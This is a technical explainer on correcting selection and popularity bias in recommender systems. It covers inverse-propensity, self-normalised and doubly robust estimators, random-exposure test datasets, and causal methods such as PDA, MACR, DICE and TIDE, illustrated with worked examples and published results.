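A hospital's records show how each patient did on the drug the doctor chose, but not how the same patient would have done on another. If doctors give drug A mainly to mild cases, A will look better than it is. A recommender's log is similarly incomplete, because it records each user's responses to only some of the items. Schnabel and colleagues argue that both problems can be corrected in the same way, by estimating how likely each response was to be recorded and giving more weight to the unlikely ones.

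Suppose a model predicts a rating for each of $U$ users and $I$ items, and $\delta_{ui}$ is the size of its error for user $u$ and item $i$. Its true average error is

$$R = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{ui}$$

An analyst can calculate $\delta_{ui}$ only where the log has a rating. Let $O_{ui}$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P_{ui}$ be the propensity, the probability that $O_{ui}$ is 1. The inverse-propensity estimator is

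$$\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\frac{O_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

A rating with a 10% chance of entering the log therefore counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar ratings that are missing from it.

The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over all the logs chance could have produced equals the true error. Only $O_{ui}$ depends on chance, and its average value is $P_{ui}$, so

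$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}}\big] &= \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\frac{\mathbb{E}[O_{ui}]}{P_{ui}}\,\delta_{ui}\\ &= \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{ui} = R\end{aligned}$$

The proof requires every propensity to be correct and above zero. A site's operators know the propensities if the site chooses what to show with fixed probabilities, as an advertising system can. If users pick items for themselves, the analyst has to estimate the propensities.

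### When the worse predictor looks better

To check the estimator, Schnabel and colleagues needed data with no missing ratings. They took 100,000 MovieLens ratings, filled in the missing ones with matrix factorisation and adjusted the results to a realistic spread of one to five stars. Then they hid about 95% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were the most likely to stay visible, and each star below four cut the chance by a factor of four, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a five-star one.

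They compared two predictors whose only errors were an equal number of wrong five-star predictions. One predicted five stars for films that deserved one, and the other for films that deserved four.

| Mistake | True average error | Visible ratings, unweighted | Visible ratings, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars predicted, one deserved | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars predicted, four deserved | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

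The first predictor has four times the error of the second, because each of its mistakes is off by four stars instead of one. But only 1/64 as many of its mistakes are visible, so without weights its error appears to be about a sixteenth of the other's. The weighted figures are averages over 50 random choices of which ratings to hide.

These weights used the exact propensities, which a real site may not have. Schnabel and colleagues also tried estimated propensities of varying accuracy, and even the least accurate did no worse than using no weights. But their estimates assumed that the propensity depended only on the star rating, which was true here because they had hidden the ratings that way. They therefore tested noisy estimates, but not estimates based on a wrong assumption about what the propensities depend on.

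### Self-normalising and training

The weighted total also varies with how many ratings happen to enter the log. Suppose a table has 100 cells, each with a 10% propensity, and the model's error is 2 in every cell. The log should contain about 10 ratings. If it happens to contain 13, the estimate is 13 × 2 / 0.1 / 100 = 2.6. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cells:

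$$\hat{R}_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_{u,i} O_{ui}\,\delta_{ui}/P_{ui}}{\sum_{u,i} O_{ui}/P_{ui}}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 130, so the estimate is 260 / 130 = 2, which is correct. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias but usually reduces the noise. For one predictor in the MovieLens experiment, it cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012. It made little difference to measures of ranking quality.

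The same weights can be used in training. Schnabel and colleagues' version of matrix factorisation minimises

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{filled}} \frac{\left(r_{ui} - q_i^{\top}p_u - a_u - b_i - c\right)^2}{P_{ui}} + \lambda\left(\sum_u\|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i\|q_i\|^2\right)$$

where $a_u$, $b_i$ and $c$ allow for generous users, well-liked items and the overall average. Apart from the division by $P_{ui}$, this is ordinary matrix factorisation, so existing software needs little change. In the MovieLens simulation, a five-star rating would have a weight of about 3 and a one-star rating about 190.

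### Four sets of test data

Testing such a method on real users requires their responses to items that neither they nor a recommender system selected. Most studies use one or more of four public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the test responses | Test responses | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 users rated 10 random songs each | 54,000 | 311,704 |
| Coat | 290 people rated 16 random coats each | 4,640 | 6,960 |
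| KuaiRec | 1,411 users saw nearly all of 3,327 videos | 4,676,570 | 12,530,806 |
| KuaiRand-Pure | an app put random videos into 27,285 users' feeds | 1,186,059 | 1,436,609 |

Schnabel and colleagues collected the Coat data by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to browse an online shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each person then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. The Yahoo data combine ratings of songs users had picked themselves with ratings of random songs from a list of 1,000. In both cases people rated the random items because someone asked them to, so the ratings don't show what they would have played or bought. Both datasets are also small, and neither records when people gave their ratings.

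The other two datasets come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose users and videos so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible. They then spent 15 days inserting the remaining videos into those users' feeds, until the table of users and videos was 99.6% full. Selecting on past views favours popular videos, as Gao and colleagues admit, and probably heavy users as well. They also removed every user-video pair in this table from the training log. In the log, 1,411 active users therefore appear never to have watched any of the 3,327 test videos, and a model trained on it may treat the missing views as a sign of dislike.

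*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a true experiment. For about two weeks in 2022, the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. It recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time. The researchers began with more than 200,000 users but kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, which again favours heavy users. The pool was also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the full log.

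None of this rules out conformity, since people may watch a randomly chosen video because it has many likes.

### Results on songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues' weighted model reduced the mean squared error by 48% on the Yahoo songs, from 1.891 to 0.989, and by 9% on the coats, from 1.202 to 1.093. It also beat a more complicated model that learned the ratings and the pattern of missing data together.

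For the coats, they estimated propensities from facts such as the person's age group, the coat's colour and whether the shop had promoted it. For the songs, they assumed that the propensity depended only on the rating $r$ and used Bayes' rule:

$$P(O=1 \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid O=1)\,P(O=1)}{P(r)}$$

The two probabilities in the numerator are the share of recorded ratings that have each value and the share of user-song pairs that have a rating. Both can be calculated from the log. The denominator, $P(r)$, is the share of ratings that would have each value if every user rated every song. It has to be estimated from ratings of randomly chosen songs, so they set aside 5% of those ratings for it.

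Much of the improvement on songs could have come from learning that people dislike most songs. According to figures in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024), 51% of ratings in the Yahoo data are one star and 3% are five stars, for an average of 1.83. Predicting 1.83 for every user and song would give a mean squared error of about 1.11, which is 87% of the weighted model's improvement over the uncorrected model. Lowering every prediction by the same amount can make predicted ratings much more accurate without changing the order of anyone's recommendations.

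### Where the methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have measured ranking and found smaller gains. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied about 20 corrections to the same neural recommender. None of them used random-exposure data to estimate propensities. The table gives NDCG for the top 5 songs or coats and the top 50 videos.

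| | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.623 | 0.674 | 0.643 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.647 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.644 | 0.677 | 0.650 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.679 | about 0.71 | 0.666 |

On Coat, results for the same method typically varied by about 0.01 from run to run, roughly as much as the gain from simple weighting. Zhang and colleagues did better by also modelling a correlation between the unexplained part of a user's decision to respond and the unexplained part of their preference. This relies on assuming both parts follow a normal distribution.

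Other recent work extends the weights or relies on them less. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) adapts propensities to models that predict a user's next choice, where the chance of exposure changes over time. *ConAlign* (2026) trains on the ordinary log and half of the random-exposure data, then tests on another 40% of the random-exposure data. A site would need to keep showing random items to use this method, and ConAlign's results aren't directly comparable with those of methods that learn from the log alone.

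### One rating with a weight of 100

Inverse-propensity weighting gives estimates that are correct on average, but any one estimate can be far off if some propensities are small. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 user-item pairs. For 900 of them, its error is 1 and the propensity is 50%. For the other 100, its error is 4 and the propensity is 1%. The true average error is (900 × 1 + 100 × 4) / 1,000 = 1.3.

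Suppose the log contains 450 of the common ratings. With a weight of 2 each, they contribute 0.9 to the estimate. Each rare rating has a weight of 100 and adds 0.4, so the result depends heavily on whether the log happens to contain none, one or two of them.

| Rare ratings in the log | Probability | Inverse-propensity | Self-normalised | Clipped at 5% | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
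| 1 | 37% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.30 |

Clipping sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 5%, no weight can exceed 20, so a rare rating adds only 0.08. The estimate becomes much steadier but too low on average. Raising the minimum further reduces noise but increases bias, because it moves the result closer to the unweighted one.

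Doubly robust estimation uses a second model to guess the error for every pair, including pairs with no rating. It then uses the recorded ratings to correct the guesses:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{UI}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat{\delta}_{ui} + \frac{O_{ui}\left(\delta_{ui}-\hat{\delta}_{ui}\right)}{\hat{P}_{ui}}\right]$$

$\hat{\delta}_{ui}$ is the predicted error and $\hat{P}_{ui}$ is the estimated propensity. In the table, the second model predicts the error correctly for the common pairs but predicts an error of 3 instead of 4 for the rare ones. The estimate starts at 1.2, and each rare rating adds 100 × (4 − 3) / 1,000 = 0.1. The weight is still 100, but it multiplies only the part of the error that the second model missed.

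The method is called doubly robust because the average is correct if either the propensities or the guesses are correct. If the guess for the rare pairs were 4, the estimate would be 1.3 whatever the propensities. If both are wrong, the average is biased. With a guess of 3 and a propensity estimated at 2% instead of 1%, it is 1.25, which is still closer than the 1.1 that plain weighting would give. In practice the advantage has been modest. A standard doubly robust method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison scored 0.633 on Coat, 0.678 on Yahoo and 0.649 on KuaiRec, about the same as the self-normalised weights. *PUID* points out that neither method removes the bias if a hidden cause, such as a user's salary, affects both exposure and response.

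A missing click can mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. A common form of the estimator counts every unclicked item as a negative example, then uses negative weights on the clicked items to correct for those that users would have liked but never saw. If the propensity is 5%, each click gets a weight of 20 as a positive example and −19 as a negative one, and these large opposite weights can make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues avoid the negative weights by using a softmax loss, which has no separate term for unclicked items. They also phase in the propensity weights, so that the model has learned useful vectors before the largest weights take effect.

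### Items nobody saw

Weighting can't correct for items whose propensity is zero. Suppose the model's error is 1 for every item, but the site never shows a fifth of them. Those items add nothing to the inverse-propensity sum, so the estimate averages 0.8, as if the model's error on them were zero. The self-normalised estimate is 1, which is correct only because the hidden items have the same error as the others. A doubly robust estimate uses predicted errors for the hidden items, but there are no ratings to check those predictions against.

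### What the propensity depends on

If a propensity is wrong, each pair's error counts $P_{ui}/\hat{P}_{ui}$ times on average instead of once. In the earlier example, everyone saw both the hit and the niche item, but estimating exposure from clicks gave the niche item an eighth of the hit's exposure, so its ratings would count eight times as much as they should. Zhu and colleagues note that people also find obscure items through friends or by exploring, which popularity doesn't capture. They make the popularity-based estimate less extreme by mixing it with a second estimate.

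Huang and colleagues let the propensity depend on both the item and the rating. Suppose a site has 10,000 users, and we estimate from random-exposure data that 3% of them (300 people) would give a certain song five stars and 50% (5,000 people) would give it one. If the log contains 60 five-star and 50 one-star ratings of the song, the propensities are 60 / 300 = 20% and 50 / 5,000 = 1%. Huang and colleagues do this calculation for each song, whereas Schnabel and colleagues do it once for all songs together.

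This requires far more data. The Yahoo catalogue has 1,000 songs and five possible ratings, or 5,000 combinations, but the 5% of random ratings set aside contains only 2,700 ratings. Many combinations never appear, so Huang and colleagues add a small number to every count to avoid zeros. To stabilize training, they also update the user vectors and the item vectors in turn instead of together. The table gives the mean squared error for all the versions trained this way.

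| Propensity depends on | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no correction) | 1.834 | 1.204 |
| Item only | 1.906 | 1.192 |
| Rating only | 0.976 | 1.172 |
| Item and rating | 0.963 | 1.102 |

Estimating propensities from popularity alone made the song predictions worse than no correction. Estimating them from both the item and the rating, instead of the rating alone, reduced the error by 1% on songs and 6% on coats. A neural network with no correction had an error of 1.139 on coats, lower than matrix factorisation with propensities based on either popularity or rating alone.

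Huang and colleagues then used the KuaiRec videos to simulate logs in which they controlled how much the item and the rating affected the propensity. Each single-factor method did well only when its own factor dominated. The combined method was accurate throughout, though slightly worse than the rating-only method when the rating had nearly all the influence. It is therefore the safer choice for a site that doesn't know why its ratings are missing, provided the site can collect some random-exposure data.

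### Testing new models on old logs

The weights are also meant to correct offline evaluation, in which researchers hide part of a log and test how well a model predicts it. The hidden part comes from the same exposure policy as the rest, so a new model scores higher for resembling the old one. Suppose a listener would enjoy 20 songs equally, two of them hits, and the current recommender shows only the hits, so the log contains just those two songs. A new model that recommends the same hits gets a perfect score, while a model that recommends two of the other 18 songs gets zero.

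Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a handful of items can determine the outcome of an offline comparison between models. On MovieLens, they compared the NDCG of a model trained with the BPR loss with that of a version of matrix factorisation that gives more weight to observed interactions.

| MovieLens test ratings | BPR | Weighted matrix factorisation |
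|---|---|---|
| All 200,018 | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| All except the four most popular films (99%) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The four most popular films (1%) | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR wins overall because of four films out of 3,449. Jadidinejad and colleagues compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a trend found within them. In their medical example, one kidney-stone treatment succeeded more often than another for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was still lower, 78% against 83%, because doctors used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat.

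The MovieLens result differs from the kidney example, where the better treatment won in both groups, because BPR really was better at ranking the four popular films. Which model is better overall depends on how much those films should count, and MovieLens has no random-exposure data to settle that. The Yahoo data include ratings of randomly chosen songs. BPR narrowly beat matrix factorisation on the ordinary test (0.270 to 0.266), helped by five songs that supplied 8% of the ratings, but narrowly lost on the random songs (0.169 to 0.172).

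To see whether the problem was general, Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models on ordinary test data and again on random-exposure data. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Ordinary test | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.622 | 0.202 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 0.644 | 0.225 |
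| Popular and other items scored separately, then averaged | 0.710 | 0.283 |
| Five most popular items left out | 0.722 | 0.509 |

A τ of 0.202 means that the ordinary Coat test ranks two models correctly only about 60% of the time. Inverse-propensity weights did not improve the agreement significantly, but the fault may lie in the propensities, which Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated from popularity. Their own method, which averages the two groups' scores, weighted by each group's share of the ratings, did better. Leaving out the five most popular items worked even better on Coat, but on Yahoo it reduced the agreement from 0.599 to 0.407 when only the top five recommendations counted.

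Users' own choices can produce the same kind of error that Jadidinejad and colleagues attribute to the recommender that collected the data. The recommender can't be the whole explanation for the Coat dataset, where people browsed the shop for themselves.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, repeated the exercise with newer data. For films, they compared the ordinary test with 51 MovieLens users' judgements of how much they wanted to watch films suggested by several algorithms. Agreement was at best 0.43, or 0.29 when only the top ten recommendations counted. For videos, they used KuaiRec's nearly complete table, and every version of the ordinary test gave a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59. Someone using the worst version to choose between two models would pick the wrong one about 80% of the time.

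Parajuli and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the reversal, including their use of viewing time as a rating and the lack of time order in the KuaiRec data. The way Gao and colleagues built the dataset may also contribute. They removed all the test pairs from the training log, so a model that predicts the log well may learn that these users avoid the videos in the complete table, which is used to test it.

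## Popularity removed in training and restored in ranking: the Kwai, Douban and Tencent experiments

Propensity weights based on popularity make every click on a popular item count for less, whether the clicks came from exposure or quality. In *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) instead propose Popularity-bias Deconfounding and Adjusting (PDA), which tries to keep popularity out of what the model learns about users' tastes, then adds it back when the site ranks items. They argue that some items are popular because they are good or in fashion, so a site that ignores popularity altogether will make worse recommendations.

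### Two paths from popularity to a click

PDA assumes that popular items get more exposure, because recommenders trained on past clicks favour them, and more clicks from the people who see them, because many users follow the crowd. In the causal graph, popularity $Z$ therefore has one arrow to the exposed item $I$ and another to the click $C$, which makes it a confounder. The click also depends on how well the user $U$ and the item match. Zhang and colleagues assume that users click only on what the system shows them, and they leave search out of the graph.

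They accept conformity as a normal part of users' behaviour. The path they want to close is the one through exposure, which gives popular items extra clicks even from users they don't suit well. Deleting the arrow from $Z$ to $I$ closes it. With $P'$ for probabilities in the altered graph, the derivation is

$$\begin{aligned}P(C \mid do(U,I)) &= P'(C \mid U,I)\\ &= \sum_z P'(C \mid U,I,z)\,P'(z \mid U,I)\\ &= \sum_z P'(C \mid U,I,z)\,P'(z)\\ &= \sum_z P(C \mid U,I,z)\,P(z)\end{aligned}$$

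The second line splits the cases by level of popularity. The third line follows because, without the arrow, an item's popularity is unrelated to whether the site shows it. The last line returns to the original graph because deleting the arrow doesn't change how users respond to an item or how common each level of popularity is.

An ordinary model estimates $P(C \mid U,I)$ instead, which has $P(z \mid I)$ in place of $P(z)$. By Bayes' rule, $P(z \mid I)$ is proportional to $P(I \mid z)\,P(z)$, so the ordinary estimate contains an extra factor, $P(I \mid z)$, which reflects how readily the site shows items of that popularity. A popular item therefore benefits both from users copying each other and from the site continuing to show it.

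### Splitting the score

The adjustment needs each item's click rate at every level of popularity, and no log contains that. Zhang and colleagues get round the problem by assuming a simple form for the score:

$$s_{ui}^t = M_{ui} \times (m_i^t)^{\gamma}$$

$m_i^t$ is item $i$'s share of all clicks in period $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly popularity affects clicks. The match term $M_{ui}$ comes from the inner product $x$ of the user's and item's vectors. It equals $x+1$ if $x$ is positive and $e^x$ otherwise, so it is always above zero. The adjustment then becomes

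$$\sum_z M_{ui}\,z^{\gamma}P(z) = M_{ui}\,\mathbb{E}[Z^{\gamma}]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}[Z^{\gamma}]$ is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A site can therefore train on the full product with the BPR loss, then rank by $M_{ui}$ alone. Zhang and colleagues call this version PD. During training, the popularity factor accounts for part of a popular item's clicks, so training is less likely to encode popularity as a separate direction in the vectors.

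PDA goes one step further and multiplies the match term by a forecast of popularity in the next period:

$$\tilde m_i = m_i^T + \alpha\,(m_i^T - m_i^{T-1})$$

where $T$ is the latest period and $\alpha$ controls how far the forecast extends the recent trend.

Suppose that, for a given user, a hit video has a match term of 1.5 and a popularity of 0.04, a niche video has a match term of 1.8 and a popularity of 0.01, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The hit scores 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 and the niche video scores 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the hit ranks first. On match terms alone, the niche video would rank first. If the hit's popularity has fallen from 0.06 to 0.04 since the previous period and the niche video's has risen from 0.004 to 0.01, then with $\alpha = 1$ their forecast popularities are 0.02 and 0.016. Using these forecasts, the hit scores 0.21 and the niche video 0.23, so the niche video ranks first, but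 by a smaller margin than on match terms alone.

At the current popularity of 0.04 and 0.01, the hit ranks first only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.25 and chose the one that was most accurate on held-out clicks, so their $\gamma$ gives good predictions but doesn't measure conformity. The formula also assumes that doubling an item's popularity multiplies its score by the same factor for every user and every item.

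### Predicting the next period's clicks

The three datasets are 7.7 million clicks on the short-video app Kwai over about two weeks, 7.2 million Douban film ratings from 2010 onwards, and 1.8 million likes on Tencent's short-video platform over 11 days. Zhang and colleagues counted every Douban rating as a positive response, whatever its value. They divided each dataset into ten periods of equal length, trained on the first nine, and used the last for tuning and testing.

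They also measured popularity drift, the change in items' shares of clicks between two periods. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if every item keeps its share and log 2 (about 0.69) if no item gets clicks in both periods. Drift was much larger on Kwai than on Douban or Tencent, and on all three it grew with the time between periods.

The table gives recall for the top 20 items.

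| | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items in the whole log | 0.0014 | 0.0218 | 0.0145 |
| Most popular items in the latest period | 0.0074 | 0.0398 | 0.0360 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0054 | 0.0274 | 0.0553 |
| Matrix factorisation with the forecast | 0.0201 | 0.0486 | 0.1072 |
| PD (popularity removed) | 0.0143 | 0.0453 | 0.0715 |
| PDA (popularity removed, forecast added) | 0.0288 | 0.0565 | 0.1398 |

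PDA has the highest recall on all three datasets, but adding a popularity forecast to ordinary matrix factorisation helped more than removing popularity's influence in training did. When both models used the forecast, PDA's training method improved recall by 43% on Kwai, 16% on Douban and 30% on Tencent. Recommending the latest period's most popular items to everyone beat personalised matrix factorisation on Kwai and Douban.

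PD's gains are puzzling because it ignores popularity, while the test clicks favour popular items. Part of the explanation may be that ordinary matrix factorisation learns popularity from the whole log, including clicks on items that are no longer popular. Removing this outdated popularity would improve predictions even if the match terms were no closer to users' real tastes. The gain was largest on Kwai, where popularity drifted most. That result fits both this explanation and the one Zhang and colleagues prefer, that confounding does more damage where popularity changes quickly.

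PD also spread its recommendations more evenly. Zhang and colleagues sorted the items by popularity into ten groups, each with the same total number of clicks. Matrix factorisation gave the most popular groups far more than a tenth of the recommendations each, whereas PD stayed closer to a tenth for every group. They take this as evidence that PD doesn't amplify popularity. But giving each group a tenth matches the distribution of clicks in the log, which already includes the effects of past exposure.

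### Confounder, mediator or sign of quality

Good evidence supports both of PDA's premises in general. Recommenders favour popular items, and the Music Lab experiments showed that people choose songs partly because others have. The graph is more doubtful for these datasets. Douban users can rate a film they saw at a cinema, so the site need not have shown it to them first. None of the training data record which items users saw and passed over. PD compares clicked items with randomly chosen unclicked ones, many of which the user never saw, so its popularity factor has to account for exposure as well as conformity.

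The graph also omits quality, although quality is one of Zhang and colleagues' reasons for restoring popularity. The site in the earlier example recorded 180 clicks on item A and 20 on item B. If 900 people saw A and 100 saw B, the items are equally good, and a $\gamma$ of 1 correctly gives them equal match terms. But the log would look the same if all 1,000 people had seen both items and 18% wanted A while 2% wanted B. In that case, equal match terms would erase a real ninefold difference in appeal.

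In the two-video example, popularity doubles the hit's score relative to the niche video's. If quality and conformity each account for a factor of 1.41, the hit's match term should be 2.12 instead of 1.5, and the hit should still rank first after the correction.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, redraw PDA's graph with popularity between the item and the click, and argue that this describes PDA's score better than the original. Popularity is then a mediator, a step through which the item affects the click. The adjustment formula no longer gives the full effect of showing the item, because it averages over something the item causes. Cavenaghi and Stella's view that choosing a film also fixes its popularity leads to the same objection.

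PDA treats popularity as a confounder during training and averages it out, then restores the popularity each item is likely to have when ranking, as a mediator graph would require. The dispute over whether popularity is a confounder or a mediator therefore matters less for predicting clicks than it seems to, though it matters a great deal to anyone who reads the match term as a measure of taste.

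### Popularity counted from the clicks it explains

PDA is trained to explain each click using the item's share of all clicks in the same period. That share includes the click itself and later ones, although a cause has to come before its effect. If a video gets only one click in a period, its popularity for that period comes entirely from the click it is used to explain.

One more click makes no difference for a video with 10,000, but the timing of the clicks still can. Zhao and colleagues date a nearly identical Douban dataset from January 2010 to March 2017, so a tenth of that span is almost nine months. A rating from the first week of those nine months could be "explained" by ratings from eight months later.

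The overlap also gives $\gamma$ too much influence. An item's popularity in a period predicts its clicks in that period perfectly, because it is those clicks divided by the total. In a model that fitted click rates directly, the match terms would explain only differences in personal taste if $\gamma$ were 1, but would also contain most of the items' popularity if $\gamma$ were 0.1. Using the previous period's popularity, as PDA already does when it ranks, would put the cause before the effect.

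Changes over time give the model some information because they show the same item at different levels of popularity. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each period's popularity with a single figure for the whole log, PD did far worse. But an item's popularity can change because of promotion, copying or a real change in what people want, and click counts alone can't show the cause.

Restoring popularity also brings back the feedback loop. Under the ranking formula, an item with no clicks in the last two periods has a forecast of 0, so its score is 0 however well it suits the user. If people can find the item only on the site, its score will stay at 0.

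### MACR: a direct effect to subtract

A method from the previous year treats popularity as something an item adds to its own score. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, draw one path from the item to the score through its match with the user, and another directly from the item to the score. Their method, MACR, trains on the product of a match score $\hat y_k$, an item score $\hat y_i$ that rises with popularity, and a user score $\hat y_u$ that is higher for people who click a lot. To rank items, it asks what the product would be if the match were fixed at a constant $c$, and subtracts the answer. That leaves

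$$\text{score}_{ui} = (\hat y_k - c)\,\sigma(\hat y_i)\,\sigma(\hat y_u)$$

The user factor is the same for every item on one person's list, so it affects training but not the order of the list. Suppose a hit has a match score of 4 and an item factor of 0.9, while a niche item has a match score of 5 and an item factor of 0.5. Before the subtraction, the hit scores 3.6 and the niche item 2.5. With $c = 3$, the hit scores 0.9 and the niche item 1.0. If $c$ is larger than every match score, greater popularity always lowers an item's score. With $c = 29$, the niche item would score −14.5 even if its match score were 0, and would still rank above the hit, which scores −22.5. For one model tested on news data, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose until $c$ reached about 29.

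Wei and colleagues tested MACR on five datasets, using test clicks sampled so that every item appeared equally often. On MovieLens, it raised the share of users with at least one correct item in their top 20 from 5.8% to 14.0%. The average improvement over matrix factorisation was 153%. On a news dataset, MACR recommended the most popular articles less often but was better at finding the readers who wanted them, so it did more than rank popular articles lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore other causes of clicks, including quality, so MACR can also remove the advantage an item has because it is good.

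### DICE: conformity in separate vectors

MACR has one popularity score per item, and PDA uses one exponent for everybody. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, object that people conform to different degrees and about different things. A keen cyclist may buy a bestselling bicycle for its gears, and an office worker may buy the same one because it sells well. Their method, DICE, gives every user and item one vector for interest and another for conformity, and adds the two inner products:

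$$s_{ui} = \langle u^{\text{int}}, i^{\text{int}}\rangle + \langle u^{\text{con}}, i^{\text{con}}\rangle$$

The sum doesn't determine how much of a click comes from interest and how much from conformity, so DICE compares clicked items with unclicked ones. If someone clicks an obscure film and not a famous one, conformity can't explain the choice, and DICE treats the click as evidence of greater interest in the obscure film. If someone clicks the famous film and not the obscure one, either cause could be responsible, so DICE uses that comparison to train the conformity vectors and the total score, but not the interest vectors.

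The inference fails if the user was never shown the famous film. It also treats popularity as a proxy for conformity, so choosing a film that is famous because it is good counts as following the crowd.

On MovieLens, DICE raised matrix factorisation's recall in the top 20 from 0.129 to 0.163, compared with 0.141 for the best form of propensity weighting. On Netflix data, it raised recall from 0.112 to 0.126. The MovieLens gain depended on comparing each clicked item with unclicked items that were much more or much less popular. When the unclicked items were chosen at random instead, recall fell to 0.127. Dropping the separate training task for conformity barely affected accuracy.

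Zheng and colleagues checked the conformity and interest vectors by making recommendations from each separately. For lists of more than 40 items, over half of the recommendations from the conformity vectors were also on the list of the most popular items overall. This is weak evidence that the vectors capture conformity, since DICE trains them to rank items by popularity. Recommendations from the interest vectors included almost none of the most popular items, which they regard as a success. But if popular films are often good, recommendations based on true interest should include some of them.

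The test data were not as random as the paper suggests. Like Wei and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues sampled an ordinary log in a way that favoured unpopular items, and they describe the result as what a random policy would produce. But if only ten fans saw a niche film, resampling can give their ratings more weight but can't tell us what anyone else would have thought of it. The random-exposure datasets contain that information because people responded to items chosen at random.

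### TIDE: lasting quality and passing conformity

Zhao and colleagues try to separate the good part of popularity from the bad by using time. They assume that an item's quality stays constant while conformity depends on recent clicks. Their method, TIDE, predicts a click from

$$\hat y_{ui}^t = \tanh(q_i + c_i^t) \times \text{softplus}(m_{ui}), \qquad c_i^t = \beta_i \sum_{l} e^{-(t-t_l)/\tau}$$

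$q_i$ is the item's quality, $m_{ui}$ is its match with the user, and softplus keeps the match term positive. The sum includes only clicks on the item at times $t_l$ before $t$, so TIDE avoids PDA's problem with timing. A click of age $\tau$ counts 37% as much as a new one. $\beta_i$ allows some items to attract more conformity than others.

TIDE uses the whole formula to predict clicks, but sets conformity, $c_i^t$, to 0 and keeps quality, $q_i$, when recommending what people will like. Suppose two items suit a user equally well. One is a passing craze with a quality of 0.2 and a conformity of 0.6, and the other is a steady favourite with a quality of 0.4 and a conformity of 0.1. The craze ranks first in the click forecast, with a score of 0.66 against 0.46. Without conformity, the favourite ranks first, with 0.38 against 0.20.

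Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that measures preference more directly than future clicks do. They took the items each person rated in the final period, ranked them by predicted score, and checked how many of the top three had received a high rating. The table shows these results alongside recall for future clicks on Douban.

| | Clicks, Douban | High ratings, Douban | High ratings, Amazon CDs | High ratings, Ciao |
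|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.0227 | 0.442 | 0.694 | 0.549 |
| DICE | 0.0219 | 0.443 | 0.693 | 0.551 |
| PD | 0.0350 | 0.425 | 0.696 | 0.585 |
| PDA | 0.0400 | 0.422 | 0.700 | 0.528 |
| TIDE, with conformity | 0.0417 | 0.392 | 0.706 | 0.546 |
| TIDE, without conformity | not reported | 0.465 | 0.718 | 0.587 |

On Douban, PD and PDA predicted clicks much better than matrix factorisation but were slightly worse at picking out the films people rated highly. TIDE with conformity predicted clicks best and did worst on ratings. Predicting clicks better is therefore not enough to show that a model has recovered preferences. The pattern is less clear on other datasets. On Amazon CDs, PDA beat matrix factorisation on both tests. On Ciao, a much smaller set of product reviews, PD did nearly as well on ratings as TIDE without conformity.

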